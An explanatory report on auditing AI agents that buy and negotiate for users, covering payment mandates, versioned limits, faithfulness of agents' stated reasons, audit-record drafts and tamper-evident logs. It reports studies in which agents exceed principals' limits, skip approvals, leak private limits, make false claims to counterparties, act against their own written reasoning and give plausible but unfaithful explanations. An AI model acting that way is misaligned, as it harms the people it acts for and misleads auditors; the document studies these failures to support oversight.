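Few purchases produce AP2 records so far. The documentation page *AP2*, from the web-software company Lumar, still listed adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, three months after the protocol was donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which connects shopping agents with merchants, uses AP2 mandates only if both sides declare support for them.

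### Agreements as reasons for action

Payment mandates work best for a purchase with a few clear limits. Other tasks fall under rules from several organisations at once. A hospital that shares X-rays for research, for instance, has to respect both data-protection law and the conditions each patient has set. Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen (2025), in *JustAct*, propose that an agent justify each action by attaching the policy statements that permit it. An auditor then checks three things:

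- **Valid:** the attached statements, taken together, do not produce an error under the shared policy language.
- **Sourced:** the named author of each statement really made it.
- **Based:** the attached statements include the agreement the agent cites, and that agreement is in force.

Suppose the traveller in the flight case works for a company, and the two have agreed that any fare above $400 is an error unless the traveller approves it. To buy the $1,150 ticket, the agent would have to attach the traveller's approval. The purchase would not be valid without the approval, and it would not be sourced if the agent invented one. The agent has to find a justification, and the auditor only has to check it.

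Esterhuyse and colleagues prove that later statements and agreements cannot overturn a decision that an action is permitted now. But parties can replace an agreement, so an auditor has to judge each action by the agreement in force when the agent acted.

Their definitions let an agent choose which supporting statements to attach, so it can leave out the traveller's announcement that the limit is now $300. The new limit reliably binds the agent only if it becomes part of the agreement or the agreement already requires a fresh approval for each purchase.

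### Two signatures on a "flexible ticket"

To sign a document digitally, a program computes a hash of the text and combines it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. If someone later changes a $380 fare to $390, verification fails.

A signed mandate may not prove who approved a purchase. AP2 allows a trusted company that provides agents to sign an open mandate with its own key after the user gives approval. The signature then proves only that the company vouched for the user's approval. If the user denies having approved the purchase, checking the signature cannot show whether the company's claim is true.

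A signature also cannot show that both sides meant the same thing. Suppose that the user's agent and the airline's agent both sign the text "flexible economy ticket, $380". The user's agent takes "flexible" to mean that the user can cancel and get $380 back. The airline means that the user can change the date by paying any difference in fare, but cannot get a refund. Both signatures are valid and the two copies are identical. The disagreement surfaces only when the user cancels. An auditor can then prove that the parties agreed to the words, but cannot tell from the words alone what the airline owes.

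*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) finds the same weakness in messages between agents. A request to book a flight can follow the required format and still contain a phrase that the receiving model has to interpret for itself. The several remedies each have drawbacks.

**Shared vocabularies.** The agents could cite a published definition of "flexible", including its version. FIPA messages already had a field for naming a vocabulary, but naming one does not ensure that both programs apply it in the same way. Somebody also has to write the definitions and keep them up to date. This seems feasible for airline fares, which many companies sell in similar forms, but much less so for a one-off contract. In Correa de Sá and colleagues' Liquid Interfaces, agents negotiate meaning as they go, so they don't have to agree on a vocabulary beforehand, but saving the negotiation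 becomes more important.

Before accepting an offer, the user's agent could restate the terms as a question about a specific event, such as "If the user cancels two days before departure, will the airline return $380?" Asking "So the ticket is flexible?" would only repeat the ambiguity. AP2 has the agent restate the purchase to the user, but this doesn't check whether the user's agent and the airline's agent understand the terms the same way. Restatement needs no prior standard, but it only catches misunderstandings that one of the agents thinks to ask about. A language model may also say yes too readily, although a recorded "yes" would at least give the user something to rely on.

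**Structured fields beside free text.** The offer could put the refund amount, cancellation deadline and change fee in separate fields, with free text for anything the fields miss. Software can check the fields, but each one needs a definition, since "refundable: true" might mean money or a voucher. The text may also contradict the fields, so the parties should agree in advance on which prevails.

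In the flight case, the refund is probably best written as a commitment: if the user cancels by 6 p.m. on 3 May, the airline will pay $380 to the original card within 30 days. This replaces the word "flexible" with events that an auditor can check. Doing this for every phrase in a negotiation would be excessive, but it makes sense for price, cancellation and deadlines, where disputes are likely and the possible outcomes are easy to list.

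### Which version of the mandate?

An agent can agree to clear terms that its principal never authorised. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, uses a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench to measure how often this happens. In it, an agent negotiates for a simulated person over issues such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. The benchmark has 252 situations, each played against seven counterparty tactics, for a total of 1,764 scenarios. The counterparty follows fixed rules, so every model faces the same opponent.

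Each principal gives its agent two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer better than the first without asking, and may never accept one worse than the second, which is the principal's limit. For offers between the two, it has to ask the principal. In 30% of the scenarios, the principal tightens the limit at the third turn. In 10%, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

Liu tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 1,435 of the scenarios. "Faithful success" means the agent reached the correct outcome without breaking the limit, skipping a required approval or disclosing what it should have kept private.

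| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Faithful success, by model | 6% to 75% of scenarios |
| Deal outside the current limit, by model | 1% to 26% of scenarios |
| Deal or document shared without a required approval, by model | 2% to 23% of scenarios |
| Deals that broke at least one duty, all models together | 48% of 13,755 deals |
| Deals after a tightening that met only the old limit | 13% |
| Deals after a tightening that were outside the current limit, including those above | 15% |

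A simple rule-based program achieved faithful success in 92% of the scenarios, so most were solvable. The 48% figure includes disclosures of private information as well as unauthorised terms. Most models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it.

One such disclosure shows why the final terms are not enough to explain a deal. An internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. The customer's agent asked for $165 but mentioned that the customer would complain about anything below $145, and the provider settled at $145. The deal was within the customer's limit, so a record of the terms alone would show no problem. An auditor would need the agent's message to see why the customer got no more.

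The results on tightened limits are the most important for record-keeping. About 13 of every 15 deals outside the current limit would have been acceptable under the old one. An auditor who had saved only the original mandate would have cleared most of these deals. The agents had received the new limits, so Liu could attribute the deals to the agents and not to a late message.

These rates may not apply to the best current agents. Liu used synthetic scenarios in English, ran the models with little or no explicit reasoning, and did not test the leading commercial models. The scripted counterparty also exploited disclosed limits more aggressively than language models usually do. Even if an agent never makes this mistake, proving that requires a record.

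Each acceptance should cite the offer and the version of the mandate under which the agent accepted it. If the user lowers the mandate's price limit from $400 to $350 at 10:02:20 and the agent accepts a $380 fare at 10:02:30, the deal satisfies version 1 of the mandate but breaks version 2. The agent was at fault if version 2 reached it at 10:02:25, but it could not have known about the new limit if version 2 arrived at 10:02:40. The auditor therefore needs to know when the user issued each version, when the agent received it and when the agent accepted the offer.

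AP2 provides part of this. The hash in a closed mandate identifies the open mandate that the agent used, so nobody can substitute a more generous one later. However, AP2's "mandate versioning" covers versions of the document format, not changes in the user's limits. If a user signs a $400 mandate and then a $350 one, both signatures are valid, and a payment company that sees only the first cannot tell that the second exists. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which shortens the time in which an outdated one can be used. A new mandate could also name the one it replaces, but this helps only if the company checking the payment can find out which mandate is the latest.

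## Can an agent's own statement of its reasons be relied on?

Signed offers and versioned mandates could prove that the user's agent bought a $1,150 ticket despite a $400 limit, but they could not show why. A language model will readily give a reason, and many log formats have a "reason" field to record it, but that field may hold any of four different things.

### Four kinds of text under one label

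The entries in the middle column are invented.

| Text in the log | Flight case | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's instruction | "Cheap flight, $400 at most, refundable" | What the user asked for |
| A reason declared before acting | "Economy has sold out, so I am buying business class" | What the agent put on record before anyone knew the outcome |
| The model's written reasoning | Several paragraphs comparing fares | What the model wrote on the way to its decision |
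| An explanation produced on request afterwards | "I chose business class for its flexibility" | How the model accounts for the purchase when someone asks |

Only the instruction comes from the user, so only it can establish what the user wanted. Sato (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems*, an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force. A person's signed authorisation expresses what they intend the agent to do, while the agent's declaration expresses what it claims to be doing. Logs can easily obscure this distinction. If the agent summarises the request as "the user wants a comfortable flight" and the software files the summary under "intent", an auditor may mistake the agent's interpretation for the user's wish.

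One advantage of a reason declared beforehand is that the agent cannot have adapted it to a later complaint. The model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, may have influenced the purchase, because each word a model writes depends on the words before it.

An explanation produced on request is the least reliable of the four. The model generally has no record of the computation behind its choice, so it constructs a likely account from the log, much as a different model could. In the table, the explanation describes the ticket as flexible, although the user cannot cancel it.

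### Testing a reason by changing the input

Researchers call a stated reason faithful if it describes what actually drove the action, and plausible if it sounds convincing. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) credits Jacovi and Goldberg with formalising the distinction. It also reports that Turpin and colleagues showed an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. When they added biasing influences to models' inputs, the answers changed, but the explanations never mentioned the bias.

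Researchers usually test an agent's stated reasons by changing an input and observing both its action and its explanation. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes one version of this test. A researcher takes the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning, changes them in a new prompt, and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied.

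Suppose the user's agent says it bought business class because economy had sold out. An auditor could rerun the agent on the same request, but with a refundable economy seat available at $380.

| Does the purchase change? | Does the explanation change? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Availability probably mattered, as the agent claimed |
| Yes | No | Availability mattered, but the explanation does not reflect it |
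| No | Yes | The agent mentions availability without acting on it |
| No | No | The agent would probably have bought business class anyway |

Each condition needs repeated runs because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the agent buys business class in 18 of 20 runs when economy is sold out, and in 17 of 20 when an economy seat is available. The lack of economy seats then explains almost none of its behaviour, however often the agent cites it as the reason.

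The changed input must also be one that should affect the decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the method to legal reasoning by having a model reason twice about the same facts, once under the correct legal authority and once under another. Two authorities can legitimately lead to the same verdict, so the cleaner comparison uses only cases in which the correct verdicts differ. Similarly, raising a fare limit from $400 to $450 should not stop an agent from buying a $380 ticket, so an unchanged purchase would not show whether the agent had considered the limit. Lowering the limit to $350 would be a fair test because the ticket would then exceed it.

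The legal study also measures whether the model's internal decision settles before the text first names the authority. If it does, the model probably attached the citation to a verdict it had already reached. An auditor can't tell this from an ordinary log, because the finished text looks the same either way.

### What negotiating agents write in private

In several recent negotiation experiments, researchers ask each agent for a public message and a private rationale that the other side never sees. These experiments are useful for auditors because the researchers also know each agent's true costs and limits, and can compare the message, the rationale and these facts.

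Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in trading, bargaining and auctions. In the bargaining game, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. The buyer has a private value for the item, and the seller has a private cost. An agent that fails to reach a deal gets nothing. Each reply contains a decision, a price, a public message and a "reasoning" field for a brief private rationale.

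Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making offer in 13 of 270 negotiations against another copy of itself. In 11 of these, it recommended rejecting the offer in its reasoning field. In the other two, it wrongly described the offer as profitable. A safeguard in the experiment blocked all 13 deals.

In one of the printed cases, a buyer valued the item at $41.40. The seller asked for $55, and the buyer's agent replied, "Deal, I accept $55." In the private field, the agent calculated that it would lose $13.60 and concluded that it should reject the offer. An auditor who saw only the private field would think the agent had turned the offer down.

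The layout of the reply may help explain this. The prompt listed the decision first and the reasoning last, and models write in order, so the word "accept" was probably already in the reply when the model did the subtraction. If so, the "reasoning" was an explanation written after the decision and could not have changed it. In their auction experiment, Erdogan and colleagues put the reasoning before the bid, so the reasoning could affect the bid. They did not compare the two layouts on the same task, so it is unclear how many contradictions the better order would prevent. Still, anyone designing a log should record the order in which the model produced its fields, since this takes almost no effort and shows whether the written reason could have influenced the decision.

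Another printed case shows how informative private reasoning can be. A seller with a cost of $22.40 received an offer of $25. In its private field, it worked out that the offer would bring a profit of $2.60 and that it should push for more. It then told the buyer that the offer was below its cost. The buyer inferred in its own private field that the seller's cost was probably above $25. It raised its offer to $26, the seller refused, and both lost a deal that would have left them better off.

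An auditor could detect the false claim without the reasoning field, since the seller's cost was in its prompt. The field also shows that the agent had just done the sum correctly, which makes an arithmetic slip an unlikely explanation. Erdogan and colleagues caution that the example does not establish deceptive intent, or that the false claim caused the buyer's later choice. They looked for contradictions among decisions already known to be bad, so the figure of 11 in 13 is not an estimate of how often reasoning and action disagree in general.

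Public messages are a poorer guide to an agent's reasons than private fields, because the agent writes them for someone it is bargaining with. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models haggle over cheap groceries, with 80 trials in each condition. A language model then used the agents' true price limits to rate the messages' honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means "misleading but technically true". When one side knew both limits and the other did not, the better-informed side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. In one example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price.

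Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from its deals. Its honesty score fell by 0.35 when they trained it as a buyer and by up to 0.72 when they trained it as a seller, although nothing in the reward encouraged deception. The exact scores depend on which model judges honesty, but scores from a second model also fell. This suggests that commercial pressure alone could make agents' public reasons less reliable. The study did not test whether the agents' private reasoning was more reliable.

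Some experiments make an agent's public reasons false by design. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five parties negotiate over a series of projects and secretly instructed one of them to prevent agreement. That agent had to keep its public explanations consistent with its cover identity. Every output also contained a private scratchpad, but only the action and the public rationale entered the shared transcript. An auditor could learn the saboteur's aim from its instructions, but its public rationales might read like those of any demanding negotiator.

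### Does written reasoning affect what a model does?

Storing an agent's written reasoning is of little use unless that reasoning influences its actions. The evidence suggests that it often does, though less than a reader might assume.

Sarker and colleagues ran two of their models with and without reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the rate of agreements in which a party accepted less than its own minimum fell from 67.8% without reasoning to 14.7% with it. For Grok 4.1 Fast, it fell from 45.9% to zero. Reasoning changed what these agents agreed to, but this does not establish that the reasoning text gave the true grounds for any particular vote.

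Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, found by contrast that keeping private notes affected the outcome of simulated negotiations over regulations. Without notes, two families of models reached agreement in none of 90 runs, and switching on the providers' built-in reasoning made no difference. When each agent kept a private notebook of concessions and open issues, the same models reached agreement in 84 of 90 runs. Supplying the same kind of notes ready-made had no effect, so the act of writing them seems to have mattered. An auditor would therefore need to know who wrote a note in the log to judge whether it might have shaped the outcome.

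Other researchers interfere with the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short, and count how often the decision flips. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this with a model that decides whether to intervene in a conversation. It found that raw flip rates substantially overstate the influence of reasoning, because disrupting the expected format is enough to change the model's behaviour. Comparing partial reasoning with neutral filler text removed this effect, and the decisions still depended on the reasoning to a modest but statistically reliable degree.

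*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) guards against the same error in another way. Each of its interventions has a known target answer, and it counts a success only when the model switches to that answer. In the flight case, this would mean altering the agent's internal state so that economy should look cheapest, then checking that the agent buys economy. If the agent became confused and bought nothing, the intervention would not count as a success.

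*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examines features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that researchers can switch off. Some features were active both when the model answered directly and when it reasoned in writing first, and switching these off had a large effect in both cases. Features that were active only during written reasoning contributed no additional effect. This could be good news for auditors, since the reasoning draws on the same internal processes as the answer. But it also suggests that some of a model's internal activity while it writes its reasoning has no bearing on the decision, and a reader of the log cannot tell which sentences reflect that activity.

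*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning* cites a finding from the RFEval benchmark that reinforcement-style training can make reasoning less faithful while answers stay equally accurate. A company that tests only whether its agent books the right flights would not notice the change. A model may also decide without first writing out any reasoning, so even a log of every word may contain no reason for an important decision.

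### Should the audit record include model reasoning?

*Position* describes both sides of this dispute. Korbak et al. (2025) and Guan et al. (2025) are among those interested in using written reasoning to monitor and understand models. Barez et al. (2025) warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the process behind its decision. According to *Position*, this makes the reasoning "imprecise, fragile, and misleading" as a guide.

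Supporters of logging an agent's reasoning argue that it may be the only place where a mistake appears in plain words. For example, the user's agent may have mistaken "changeable" for "refundable", or compared the fare with a limit from an earlier booking. If the operator discards the text, nobody can recover it later, and rerunning the agent would produce new reasoning instead of the original. Even a false reason can be useful to an investigator, as the seller's private arithmetic showed. The argument for logging requires only that the reasoning be right often enough to be worth reading, even if it is sometimes unfaithful.

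Sceptics would rather build audits on inputs, commitments and actions, a position close to Singh's argument for defining messages by public commitments. An investigator can establish whether the agent exceeded a $400 limit from the mandate and the price, without knowing its reason. A stated reason may even do harm. After reading a fluent account of a sold-out cabin, a busy investigator could stop looking, or the agent's supplier could use the account to present a breach as a sensible judgement. If suppliers reward agents for reasons that satisfy auditors, the agents may well learn to give such reasons whether or not they are true.

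Andric could not read the reasoning produced by the providers' built-in modes because the providers hid it. A travel company that rents a model may be in the same position, so it could be unable to follow a rule requiring it to store all reasoning. Where the text is available, it may contain confidential information, which affects who should be allowed to read it.

The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because they mostly concern different questions. The sceptics are right that a finding of breach should rest on the mandate, the terms and the payment. The evidence above doesn't justify clearing or condemning an agent on its stated reasoning alone, but it doesn't justify discarding that reasoning either. The reasoning is most useful as a lead that an investigator can check against other evidence.

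Suppose the agent wrote "this fare is refundable" just before paying, but the auditor finds that the airline's offer read "changes permitted for a fee". The auditor can rerun the agent with the offer reworded to "no refunds". If the agent now declines the ticket in most runs, a misreading is a good explanation for the original purchase. If it still buys the ticket, the refund claim probably wasn't the reason it did so.

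Reruns need the same version of the model, the full prompt and the other agents' original replies, and a supplier may have retired the model by the time a complaint arrives. They also show how the agent tends to behave, which is not quite the same as what happened during one purchase. Working out which step in a longer chain changed the outcome is a separate problem.

### Declaring the action first

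Sato's draft offers a compromise. It has the agent state its intended action and its reason in advance, so that software can compare the declaration with what follows. The procedure has four main steps:

1. In the same call that requests an action, the agent submits a declaration. This names the action, the goal, the agent's confidence from 0 to 1, and the basis for the choice, such as a rule, an instruction or the agent's own inference.
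2. An enforcement component checks the format, signs the declaration and saves it in a tamper-evident log.
3. The component checks the request against policy and permits or refuses it.
4. The component records the result. If the action went ahead, it also checks that the executed action matches the declared one.

The main advantage is that the agent submits its declaration before acting. If the component and its signing key are secure, the agent's supplier could not wait for the user's complaint and then invent a reason. The signature makes this timing hard to deny, but anyone can still dispute whether the declaration was true. The claim in the June 2026 version therefore goes too far: "Reconstructed intent is rebuttable. Committed intent is not." Sato concedes in the draft's security section that a compromised or adversarial agent may misdescribe its reasoning.

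The check is also narrow. In the May version, the component compares the name of the declared action with the name of the executed action, character by character. It does not compare the goal or the written reason with anything. For example, a user's agent could declare "ProcessPayment", one of the draft's own action names, explain that it is paying $380 for a refundable economy seat, and then pay $1,150 for business class. The log would record a match because both actions are called "ProcessPayment", though a separate policy on amounts might stop the payment.

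When the names differ, the component records a critical finding and pauses the session until a person has dealt with it. Sato lists three possible causes: a programming error, an attacker who took control after the declaration, and an agent that exploited the gap between declaring and acting. All three produce the same entry, so the finding does not reveal a motive, and a human investigator has to determine the cause.

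Declared reasons are also harder to rely on when they determine what an agent is permitted to do. One sample policy allows a payment only if the agent gives "instruction" as its basis, and another lets it close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. An agent trained to complete purchases could learn to write whatever gets the payment through. An agent that cites an instruction must identify the source, which an auditor can look up. Confidence is harder to verify because the agent is reporting on itself. The June version therefore adds a warning for agents whose confident declarations too often end in refusal or referral to a person, and it forbids granting elevated permissions on declared confidence alone.

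Some entries may not contain the agent's view at all. The May version lets simple agents leave out their reasons. When they do, the component records the basis as "unspecified" and fills in a default confidence of 0.5. An auditor who did not know this could think the agent had said it was unsure.

Adding the price and fare conditions to the comparison would make the scheme much more useful in the flight case, because an agent that declared $380 and paid $1,150 would trigger an alert. But an agent that declared and paid $1,150 would still produce a match, whatever led it to exceed the user's limit.

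## How are records from different organisations joined and protected?

A declaration that the user's agent makes before paying is stored in one company's log. The agency and the airline keep their own logs, and resolving a complaint about the $1,150 ticket may require all three. An auditor has to work out which entries belong to the same purchase and whether anyone has changed them.

### Three logs of one purchase

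Suppose that all three companies hand over their logs. In this invented extract, the agency happened to be serving a second customer at the same moment:

| Log | Local time | Identifier | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's agent | 10:02:11 | task 81 | Sends a request to the agency |
| Agency | 10:05:20 | case K-207 | Sends a fare request to the airline |
| Agency | 10:05:20 | case K-208 | Sends a fare request to the airline |
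| Airline | 10:02:06 | query 9934 | Receives a fare request, offers economy at $380 |
| Airline | 10:02:06 | query 9935 | Receives a fare request, offers business class at $1,150 |

The logs share no identifiers, so nothing connects task 81 to either of the agency's cases. The agency's clock is also three minutes fast, and the airline's is 15 seconds slow. If an auditor sorted the entries by time, the airline would appear to have received the fare requests before the user's agent had asked for anything.

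The worst gap is between the agency's output and the airline's input. Even if the auditor learns that K-207 was the user's case, they still need to know which query came from it. If it was query 9934, the airline offered the user a $380 economy seat, and the agency probably mixed up its customers. If it was query 9935, the airline offered the user only business class. Perfect clocks would not settle the question, because two messages sent in the same second can arrive in either order.

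### Causal order, audit context and delegation chains

An auditor needs the causal order of events more than their exact times. One event causally precedes another if the same party did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. For example, the user's agent writes to the agency, the agency reads the message and then writes to the airline, and the airline reads that message before making an offer. The user's request therefore comes before the airline's offer, whatever the clocks show.

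Causal order limits the possible causes of an outcome but does not identify the actual one. The agency may have received the $400 limit before it wrote to the airline and still have ignored it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace agents' work (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore does not count time order as a relationship between steps. In its scheme, one step following another never establishes that the later step depended on the earlier one.

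Each request can carry an audit context, a small set of identifiers that the receiving party copies into its own records so that their order can be recovered. Kühlewind and Birkholz would include a trace identifier, which stays the same throughout the task, and a parent identifier, which points to the immediately preceding record. The context also identifies the acting party and the party it acts for. It could travel in HTTP headers, which carry extra information with a web request, or inside the access token that an agent presents to prove its authority.

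In the flight case, the user's agent might create the trace identifier T-81. The agency would copy it into case K-207 and send it to the airline, along with the number of its own record. The airline's entry for query 9934 or 9935 would then contain T-81, and the auditor would know which offer answered the user's request. This would work without a central computer to match the records, but every party would have to pass the identifiers on. If the agency dropped them, the auditor would again have to guess which offer answered the request.

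The context can also include the delegation chain, the sequence of parties through which authority passed. When the user's agent hands a task to another agent, it should pass on less authority than it holds. For example, it might pass on permission to book fares up to $400 but not to spend the user's whole travel budget. Kühlewind and Birkholz require the chain to be append-only, so each party adds itself to the end and must not remove or reorder earlier entries.

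They distinguish two forms of this chain. The records contain a plain list of names, which is easy to search but easy to fake. The access token contains a cryptographic version, which is harder to forge. They propose that future specifications cover, among other things, how to reconcile the two forms when they differ.

### The four record types

Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture has four types of audit record. The right-hand column applies them to the flight case.

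| Record type | What it captures | Flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents | "Cheap flight, $400 at most, refundable" |
| Action | An operation, recorded where it took effect | The airline issues the ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with which limits | The user's agent lets the agency's agent book fares up to $400 |
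| Authorisation transition | A change in permission, with the old state, the new state and the cause | The user lowers the limit to $350 |

Transition records would help with outdated payment mandates, whose signatures remain valid after the user lowers the spending limit. An ordered sequence of these records would show which limit was in force when the agent accepted an offer, provided the user's side recorded every change.

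The draft contains a sample action record, in which an agent adds an event to a user's calendar:

| Field | Value in the sample | What an auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| event_id | act-456 | Which record this is |
| trace_id | trace-abc | Which task it belongs to |
| parent_id | int-001 | Which user interaction prompted it |
| timestamp | 14 May 2026, 10:00 UTC | When it happened |
| actor | agent-42 | Which agent acted |
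| on_behalf_of | user-123 | For whom |
| action | API call to calendar.service, create_event | What kind of operation it was |
| delegation_chain | user-123, agent-42 | How authority reached the agent |
| authorization | calendar.write, expires at 11:00 UTC | What the agent was allowed to do at the time |

This record is much better than the call log from the flight case because it connects the operation to a person, a request and a permission. But it omits the details of the calendar event. A flight record with the same fields would show that an agent issued a ticket for the user, but not the price or fare conditions, so an auditor could not check the purchase against the $400 limit. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and encodings as placeholders, and a finished format would need a field for these terms.

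### Each party records its own behaviour

In this architecture, the user's side records the instruction, the agents record their actions and delegations, and each service the agents call records requests as it received them, not as the agent described them. No central observer watches the whole transaction. Kühlewind and Birkholz chose this arrangement to limit how much an auditor has to trust any single party.

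It also allows the auditor to compare accounts. Suppose the records contain the following:

| Record written by | Content |
|---|---|
| User's agent | Sent the agency a request for a refundable economy fare, $400 at most |
| Agency | Received that request and sent the same terms to the airline |
| Airline | Received a request for business class with no price limit |

The first two records agree that the user's agent passed on the limit. The agency's entry is especially credible because the agency would be better off if it had never received the limit. The user's agent therefore probably did not lose it. The agency and the airline contradict each other about only one message, so the auditor can concentrate on that. If the agency signed its request, the airline can produce the signed copy to show what the agency asked for. If the airline has only its own log entry, the dispute remains open,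 but it is limited to those two companies and that message.

A company that keeps its own records can write whatever suits it. Kühlewind and Birkholz want an independent service to sign and store the records, because an agent's log of its own behaviour cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. They also allow a simpler arrangement in which each agent has its own store and sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, though they acknowledge that this requires more trust in the parties. Even so, an airline that had sent the agency a copy of its $380 offer could not later delete the offer unnoticed.

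None of this is a standard yet. Internet drafts are work in progress, anyone can submit one, and each lapses after six months unless it is renewed or replaced. The September 2026 version of Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft expires on 11 March 2027. In May, Kühlewind (2026) asked the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for a session to form a working group. The request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, listed a data model for records as the only entirely new element required. The IETF declined it on 6 July. In November, Shaw found several individual drafts on the subject but still no working group.

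### How this relates to existing standards

Three existing standards already do part of the work. Two come from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for the web.

| Standard | What it provides | What the flight case still needs |
|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV (2013) | A vocabulary for how things came about: entities, the activities that used or produced them, and the agents responsible | A way to express that two records contradict each other |
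| W3C Trace Context | A way to pass trace identifiers from one system to the next | Who is acting, for whom, and with what authority |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Common names for the details of model calls, tool calls and calls to other agents | The user's limits, the agreed terms and the applicable policy |

In PROV's terms, the airline's offer is an entity, the purchase is an activity that used it, and the ticket is an entity that the purchase generated. An "agent" in PROV is any person, organisation or program that bears responsibility, so the user and the airline would be agents too. After collecting the records, an auditor could use this vocabulary to draw the whole transaction as a graph.

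Trace Context would be used earlier, during the purchase, to give the records a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry's conventions would then give corresponding fields in each company's log the same names. Companies could use all three together. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest extending Trace Context to carry their audit context.

Wang and colleagues try to extend PROV to agents built on language models. Their nine relations include PROV's for using, generating and deriving something. Two of the nine, "support" and "contradict", have no counterpart in PROV because they compare what two items mean rather than record how they were produced. In the flight case, a log may show that the user's agent used the airline's offer before paying, but the auditor has to read the offer to judge whether it supported the agent's belief that the fare was refundable.

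Wang and colleagues also label each link by how it came to exist:

- An instrumented link comes directly from the software that runs the agent, such as an entry showing that the payment used offer 2.
- An inferred link is someone's later judgement, such as an auditor's finding that the agent would have refused the ticket if it had seen the limit.
- A declared link is the agent's own claim, such as "I chose business class because economy had sold out".

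They treat declared links as the weakest of the three. An auditor who joins the three companies' records into one graph should keep these labels, because without them a guessed link looks as reliable as a logged one.

Organisations can also join records by using the action itself instead of an identifier. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), another internet draft, proposes that each party compute a hash of the action and store it in its records. Matching hashes would then show that two records concern the same action. The draft also calls for separate records of whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the action, what the agent did, and whether the surrounding software enforced the rules.

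This works only if the parties hash exactly the same bytes. If the agency writes the fare as "380" and the airline writes "380.00", the hashes won't match. Even identical hashes may fail to match if they are stored differently, since software may store a hash as 32 raw bytes, as 64 characters, or as 64 characters with a prefix. Mih and colleagues treat a missing or incompatible format label as a failed match and say software should not guess the format. Parties with different formats can still connect their records through an explicit, signed cross-reference. A match shows only that the records belong together, not that the action was authorised or that either record is true.

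### Hash chains and signatures

Joined records are useful in a dispute only if the parties could not have rewritten them after the complaint. Few agent systems seem to offer this protection. In Wang and colleagues' review of 71 works, the descriptions of the tracing systems they compared mention no signing, attestation or other way to detect changes. They started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so they may have missed some systems, and the descriptions may omit some protections. Shaw's decision service is one system that does protect its log.

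The basic technique is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. Shaw's service computes

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

where e_i is entry number i in a fixed text format, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash.

Suppose the airline's log has 500 entries and entry 200 is the $380 offer. If an employee changes the price to $1,150, the entry no longer matches its stored hash. To hide the edit, the employee would have to recalculate all 301 hashes from entry 200 to the end, which a computer can do almost instantly. The chain therefore offers little protection against the company that owns it unless an outsider has kept one of the later hashes. If the agency had saved hash 350 the day before the edit, the saved copy would not match hash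 350 in the rebuilt chain.

A hash chain also doesn't reveal that its newest entries are missing, because the remaining links are still intact. Shaw demonstrated this by weakening the service's database so that it confirmed entries before writing them to disk. Across five crashes, the database lost seven decisions that the service had sent to clients, but every chain still passed verification.

Digital signatures add proof of who vouched for the log. If the airline signs hash 500, the signature covers all 500 entries, because that hash depends on all of them. An intruder who edits the log cannot produce a matching signature without the airline's secret key. But the airline has the key, so it can edit the log, rebuild the chain and sign it again.

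Nian and colleagues rank the protection of records on four levels, from weakest to strongest: none, append-only storage, hash chains and signatures. The ranking is a reasonable guide to protection against intruders and careless staff. In the flight case, the more likely suspect is the company that holds the signing key, so signatures may protect the records less than their rank suggests. Nian and colleagues also warn that signing a log later cannot show whether it was altered earlier. If the airline signs its entries only after the user complains, the signature protects them only from then on.

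### Transparency logs

A company could also keep two signed versions of its log, showing one to the customer and the other to a regulator. A transparency log makes this harder. It is an append-only list, run by someone else, where the company registers each record and gets a signed receipt. Web browsers rely on a similar system, Certificate Transparency, to expose improperly issued website certificates.

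A transparency log has to prove that it contains a record without sending the auditor the entire list. It does this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs. With eight records, the proof works as follows:

1. The log hashes each record, giving eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, giving four. It repeats this to get two and then one, called the root.
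3. The operator signs and publishes the root.
4. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: that of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8.
5. The auditor hashes record 3, combines it with the three hashes in order, and checks that the result equals the published root.

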